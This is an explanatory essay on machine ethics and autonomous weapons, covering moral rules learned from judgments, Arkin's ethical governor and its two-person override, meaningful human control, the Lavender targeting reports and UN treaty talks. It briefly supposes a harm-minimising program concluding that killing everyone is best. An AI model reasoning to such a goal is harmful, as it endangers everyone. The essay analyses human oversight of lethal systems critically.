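Belle reports preliminary results in which software learned models of moral scenarios and blame from data and calculated judgments efficiently. These models use plain true-or-false statements and do not yet represent beliefs or norms. He also leaves open which moral principles are worth formalising. In the reminder example, someone likewise has to decide how much an unwanted call should count against the 25 points, because that number cannot be worked out from past refusals.

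### Principles first, data second

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, object to learning moral rules from human judgments at all. They argue that no description of what people do or think proves what anyone should do, a principle known as the gap between "is" and "ought". They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from people on Twitter and soon repeated their racist remarks.

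Kim and colleagues argue that choosing better teachers does not solve the problem. They cite studies in which professional ethicists' judgments were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as other people's. That objection applies to GenEth, and the test with five ethicists could not have detected a bias that all five shared. Kim and colleagues say designers need principles that do not come from the same judgments to decide which ones are fit for training.

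Kim and colleagues instead take principles from ethical theory and write them in formal logic. Applied to a proposed plan, each principle yields a factual claim that can be tested with data. For example, a care robot's plan might be "if a patient refuses a pill, tell her it is a vitamin". A principle of generalisation, descended from Kant, requires that the plan would still work if everyone in that situation adopted it. If all care robots lied about pills, patients would presumably stop believing them. A survey could check this by asking what patients would believe, not whether lying is acceptable. The other two principles concern autonomy and utility.

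This answers the charge of copying people's prejudices, but it moves the difficulty to the choice of principles, which Kim and colleagues explain briefly but do not try to defend in the paper. Freedman and colleagues point out that ethicists support many different theories, and that it is hard to justify insisting on one. They also warn that a general theory can be too vague to program. A computer told to minimise harm, for example, might conclude that killing everyone would minimise it in the long run.

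The Andersons would add that people often agree about a case while disagreeing about the theory behind it. If so, cases are the better starting point for a reminder robot, and general principles are more useful for checking the rule it learns. The two methods can be combined this way, although Kim and colleagues would not let learned judgments play any part in deciding what is right.

### What the list of duties has already decided

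The main argument for explicit rules is that people can inspect and contest them, and the examples partly support this. Anyone who reads the five driving clauses can see the conflict between the lane and the child. A patients' group could read the kidney table and object that a 70-year-old who hardly drinks ranks below a 30-year-old who drinks heavily. Neither reader would need access to a neural network or programming skills.

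But a critic who can change only the weights has limited influence. In the kidney system, a mother of three small children and a patient who lives alone get the same score if their age, drinking and health are the same. Changing the eight weights could not separate them, because the system leaves out dependents, an attribute that ranked fourth in a survey. Attributes can also be left out deliberately to protect patients. Most participants rejected using race, and the algorithm cannot use it directly, though Freedman and colleagues accept that subtler bias may remain.

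The robot's decisions also depend heavily on how people score the cases. In the pill example, the robot accepts the first refusal of a blood pressure tablet because somebody judged that one missed dose does no harm. A more cautious nurse might have scored that refusal +1 for notifying the doctor and −1 for accepting. With the same rule, the robot would then call the doctor on the first day.

GenEth can expose some missing features, provided that somebody enters a case that needs them. If ethicists give different verdicts on two cases with identical scores, the software detects a contradiction, and they must add a duty or use a finer scale. The kidney survey has no such check. When participants disagree about two patients, the model treats the disagreement as a matter of probability, which hides the possibility that some of them wanted to know about children.

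This counts against treating a fitted rule as neutral, but it isn't a reason to prefer a system without explicit features. Delphi's designers also chose which situations to collect and whose judgments to use, and a user can't identify those choices from its answers. Existing kidney exchanges aren't neutral either. According to Freedman and colleagues, most already give weights to possible transplants, and a committee often sets these in an ad hoc and opaque way. With the fitted rule, someone who thinks that alcohol should never count against a patient can at least see that it is one of the three published attributes.

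## The use of force: rules that forbid and people who authorise

The medication robot takes its rule from ethicists' verdicts on sample cases, but engineers building an armed robot can start from rules that states and commanders have already written. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and hospitals, and a commander's rules of engagement add limits for each mission. In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, expressed some of these rules in logic and built a program that checked each proposed action against them before a simulated aircraft could fire. The program works like the shields in driverless cars, and he called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

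### Forbidden, required, or neither

A prohibition in the governor describes an attack that must not happen, and an obligation describes one that the mission's rules require. Each has a formula for the program and an explanation for the operator. One prohibition in the prototype amounts to:

target identified ∧ cultural landmark nearby → attack forbidden

When the robot's controller proposes an attack, the governor checks in order:

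1. whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty
2. whether any prohibition applies
3. whether at least one obligation applies
4. whether the expected harm to civilians stays within a limit

A single failure blocks the attack:

fire → identified ∧ ¬forbidden ∧ required ∧ (expected harm ≤ limit)

Arkin's robot attacks a lawful target only if the mission's rules require it, and an obligation to attack never overrides a prohibition. Arkin wanted a stricter test for killing than many sets of rules use, where people may do anything that isn't forbidden.

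To estimate harm, the program starts with the most effective way of attacking and looks for the version that would cause the fewest casualties and the least damage, discarding any that breaks a prohibition. If the harm is still above the limit, it tries a less effective option. It therefore stops at the first option within the limit, even if a less effective one might harm nobody.

The limit on civilian harm depends on the target's military importance, which the prototype rated from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 allowed none, and a rating of 5 allowed a high level. Arkin's team called these values purely hypothetical.

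### Two simulated missions

One scenario was based on a news report from 2006, when the American military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The simulated aircraft identified the fighters and its controller proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because a cemetery counts as cultural property.

In the other scenario, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The mission's rules required an attack on the convoy. The governor found an option that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and allowed it. That permission depended on a rating Arkin's team had chosen beforehand for the importance of targets on this mission. They set it at 2 out of 5, which they called relatively low in one place and moderate in another. With a rating of 1, the governor would have blocked the attack.

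These tests show that the program can follow its rules, but not that a robot could recognise a fighter or a taxi in a real war, because each scenario began with a correct identification. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, call the research "proof of concept only". The US Army gave the project $300,000 over three years. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers on such projects "get little or no feedback" after handing in their results, and there is no public sign that anyone fielded the governor. In a chapter for UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office, he still put battlefield use of this kind of technology "a decade or two away".

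### Two people to fire, one to stop

Arkin and colleagues also designed a "responsibility advisor" for the people in charge. Before a mission, the operator reads and accepts, one by one, each obligation and any prohibition that has changed since his training. He then types his name to take responsibility.

During the mission, one person can stop an attack at once without giving a reason. Forcing an attack that the governor has refused takes two people, ideally the operator and his immediate superior. The screen shows which rules the attack would break, and the operator has to tick off each one. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest it may be wiser to leave out the option to force an attack, so that the system can err only by not firing.

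They combine the governor's setting and the operator's override with an "exclusive or", which means that an override reverses whatever the governor has decided.

| Governor | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | No | Cannot fire |
| Hold fire | Yes | Can fire |
| Fire | No | Can fire |
| Fire | Yes | Cannot fire |

Taken literally, the table contains a trap. Suppose the operator overrides the governor to stop an attack, and a moment later a bus arrives and the governor itself switches to "hold fire". If the override is still on, it now reverses that setting and permits the attack. The two-person rule should prevent this, but only if the software notices that the meaning of the override has changed. A simpler rule avoids the problem by letting the operator's stop only ever stop:

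fire → governor permits ∧ operator has not stopped it

Arkin and colleagues report only one test of the advisor, in which an experimenter played an untrained user and the program displayed the right rules. They planned further experiments on whether the advice makes operators follow the law more closely. An operator who ticks the same boxes before every mission may stop reading them, as programmers do with an AI agent's approval prompts.

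### Can a program apply the law?

Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Critics and the UN human rights office have questioned whether machines can make such complex assessments.

Whether a soldier may lawfully attack someone depends on that person's conduct and condition. A fighter who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected, and a civilian who joins the fighting loses protection for as long as he takes part. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because it requires weighing expected deaths against expected military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Arkin's governor avoids this judgment by having a person specify the target's importance and then looking up the permitted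 harm.

The formulas also contain symbols, such as "target identified", that must be grounded in facts. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate identification in the confusion of war was a major assumption of their research. A high certainty threshold gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 people in an area are fighters, and that a classifier flags 90% of the fighters and only 5% of the civilians. It flags 9 fighters and about 50 civilians, so fewer than one in six of the people it flags is a fighter. No prohibition in the governor would catch this error, because every formula relies on the classifier's label.

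Arkin accepts much of the objection about language. In his UNODA chapter he says ethical rules are hard to program because they are abstract and imprecise, and because they conflict with each other. But he told Robohub that the logic "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases". A ban on attacking hospitals, for example, is easier to write down than proportionality.

His main reply is that robots should be compared with human soldiers. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure. It feels no fear or anger. It would also not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites this as a likely factor in the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He expects that robots will eventually have better sensors and combine information faster than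 a person could.

People do make terrible mistakes. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes how American F-15 fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, an incident in which one investigation found 130 human errors. But Arkin's reply is a prediction about robots' perception, which the governor does not provide. A robot without fear can still mistake a farmer for a fighter, and if it is confident in the mistake, a rule to hold fire when unsure won't help.

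### Meaningful human control and "appropriate" judgment

Many people who doubt that a program can apply the law want a guarantee that humans stay in control. The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of the political debate on autonomous weapons around 2013, and its users disagreed about what it required. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two necessary conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, it must always be possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person involved in the design or operation who understands both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

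Suppose a guard robot faces an enemy soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands. The commander would see this as a reason not to shoot, so a robot that can't recognise surrender fails the tracking condition. If the commander never learned of this limitation and the engineers never considered it, the system also fails the tracing condition.

The tracking and tracing conditions do not require a person to approve each shot, and such approval does not guarantee that either is met. Arkin's responsibility advisor is meant to support tracing by attaching a name to every mission and override, but a typed name does not prove that the operator understood the system. The governor can track only the reasons that somebody wrote down.

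The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes that wording from the Congressional Research Service, which advises American legislators. The research service has explained elsewhere that the policy does not require manual control of the weapon, and that a commander can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to use it.

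Both the directive and the philosophers' account therefore allow control to come before the moment of firing. But the directive's word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon decide how much judgment is needed, while outsiders can test the tracking condition, for example by checking whether the weapon reacts to surrender. The government can also change the directive without a vote in Congress, because it is department policy. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, and no replacement seems to have become public by late November. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for updated definitions because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

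Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the use of its AI models in fully autonomous weapons. According to AP, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Anthropic sued after the administration tried to stop federal agencies from using its models and to label the company a supply chain risk.

### Lavender and the time it takes to decide

Human judgment can be cursory even when a weapon is not autonomous. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported on Lavender, a program that the Israeli military used in Gaza. Citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, they wrote that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The sources said the military knew the program was wrong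 in about 10% of cases.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law.

If the reported figures were right, one officer could check the entire list in about 206 hours, compared with almost 6,200 hours at ten minutes per person. The reported check would also have been the wrong one, because confirming that someone is a man can show that the program picked out a woman by mistake, but not that it mistook a civilian man for a fighter. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught errors partly because they could open the original records and had time to do so.

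The public evidence does not settle which account is right. In November 2024 a UN special committee on Israeli practices in the occupied territories criticised AI-assisted targeting with minimal human oversight. Israel has long refused the committee access, so it did not inspect the military's own records. A log of what each reviewer saw and how long each review took would help settle the question.

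Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026), a Romanian news report, warns against automatically treating AI tools as autonomous weapons when they help identify targets but do not carry out attacks. A treaty limited to weapons that attack without human intervention could therefore fail to cover Lavender, however briefly a person reviews each target.

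When people review a list of suspects, the time pressure comes largely from how many targets commanders want, which commanders can change. Such a list seldom requires a decision in 20 seconds, whereas a pilot has only seconds to respond to a collision warning because another aircraft is approaching.

American doctrine may be moving towards less human involvement. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes targeting principles that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 but did not publish. The principles describe a shift from humans starting actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. According to the principles, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may also require "completely autonomous systems", though these would raise serious moral and legal dilemmas.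 A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two accounts can both be true, because the doctrine describes the future and the official described current practice.

### The person nearest the machine

When a strike kills the wrong people, an investigation is likely to start with whoever approved it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator takes the blame and so protects the technological system, despite having had little control over what it did. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected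 and left the pilots to fly by hand. The Detroit detective disciplined after a false facial recognition match was in a similar position.

Philosophers had already described a different worry, the "responsibility gap". Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly blame an operator for a learning machine whose behaviour he could not predict. Robert Sparrow concluded that fully autonomous weapons are unethical, because someone must be justly responsible for any war crime that might result. Elish argues that institutions may blame the nearest person anyway.

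Arkin and colleagues reply that a designer can assign responsibility openly. They exclude opaque learning methods from the governor's ethical components and let people inspect any change to its rules before a mission. This answers Matthias when a rule is at fault. But when a learned classifier identifies the targets, its errors are as hard to predict as before, and the operator has still typed his name. The advisor could then become a record of whom to blame. To avoid that, investigators would also have to hold the people who built, tested and approved the classifier responsible for its error rate.

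### A ban, binding limits or constrained use

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the coalition, warns of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and weaker accountability. It urges states to act before such systems become entrenched in military practice. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that states should never hand life-and-death decisions to machines, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. That objection concerns who decides, so evidence that robots make fewer mistakes than soldiers would not answer it.

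Others emphasise regulating use. They point out that some weapons, such as ship defences against missiles, already fire with little human involvement and that few people consider them unethical. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* suggests that uncertainty should guide how much control people can and should exert, and contrasts a fixed, known target with a moving, unidentified one. On this view, limiting where, when and against what a weapon may operate can be more effective than requiring someone to press a button.

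Advocates of fielding the technology with constraints argue that refusing it could also lead to civilian deaths. Arkin argues that robots may eventually behave more humanely than soldiers, although they will still make mistakes. He also said people are right to want the matter examined first, and described a "quasi-moratorium" that would hold back certain classes of weapon for at least ten years. Military planners add that communications can fail and people may be too slow to direct every engagement.

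The United States has favoured a non-binding text. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that the country argued at the 2021 talks that such a text would clarify what the law already requires and promote responsible behaviour.

Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts mines and bans blinding lasers. In September 2026 its expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. A review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November, gave the experts a mandate to develop one within two years and to recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to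 UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. For now, the general laws of war apply to these weapons, and no treaty deals with them specifically.

The convention works by consensus among 128 states, so any one of them can block a result. Some observers therefore want states to consider negotiating outside it. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines was negotiated that way, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.
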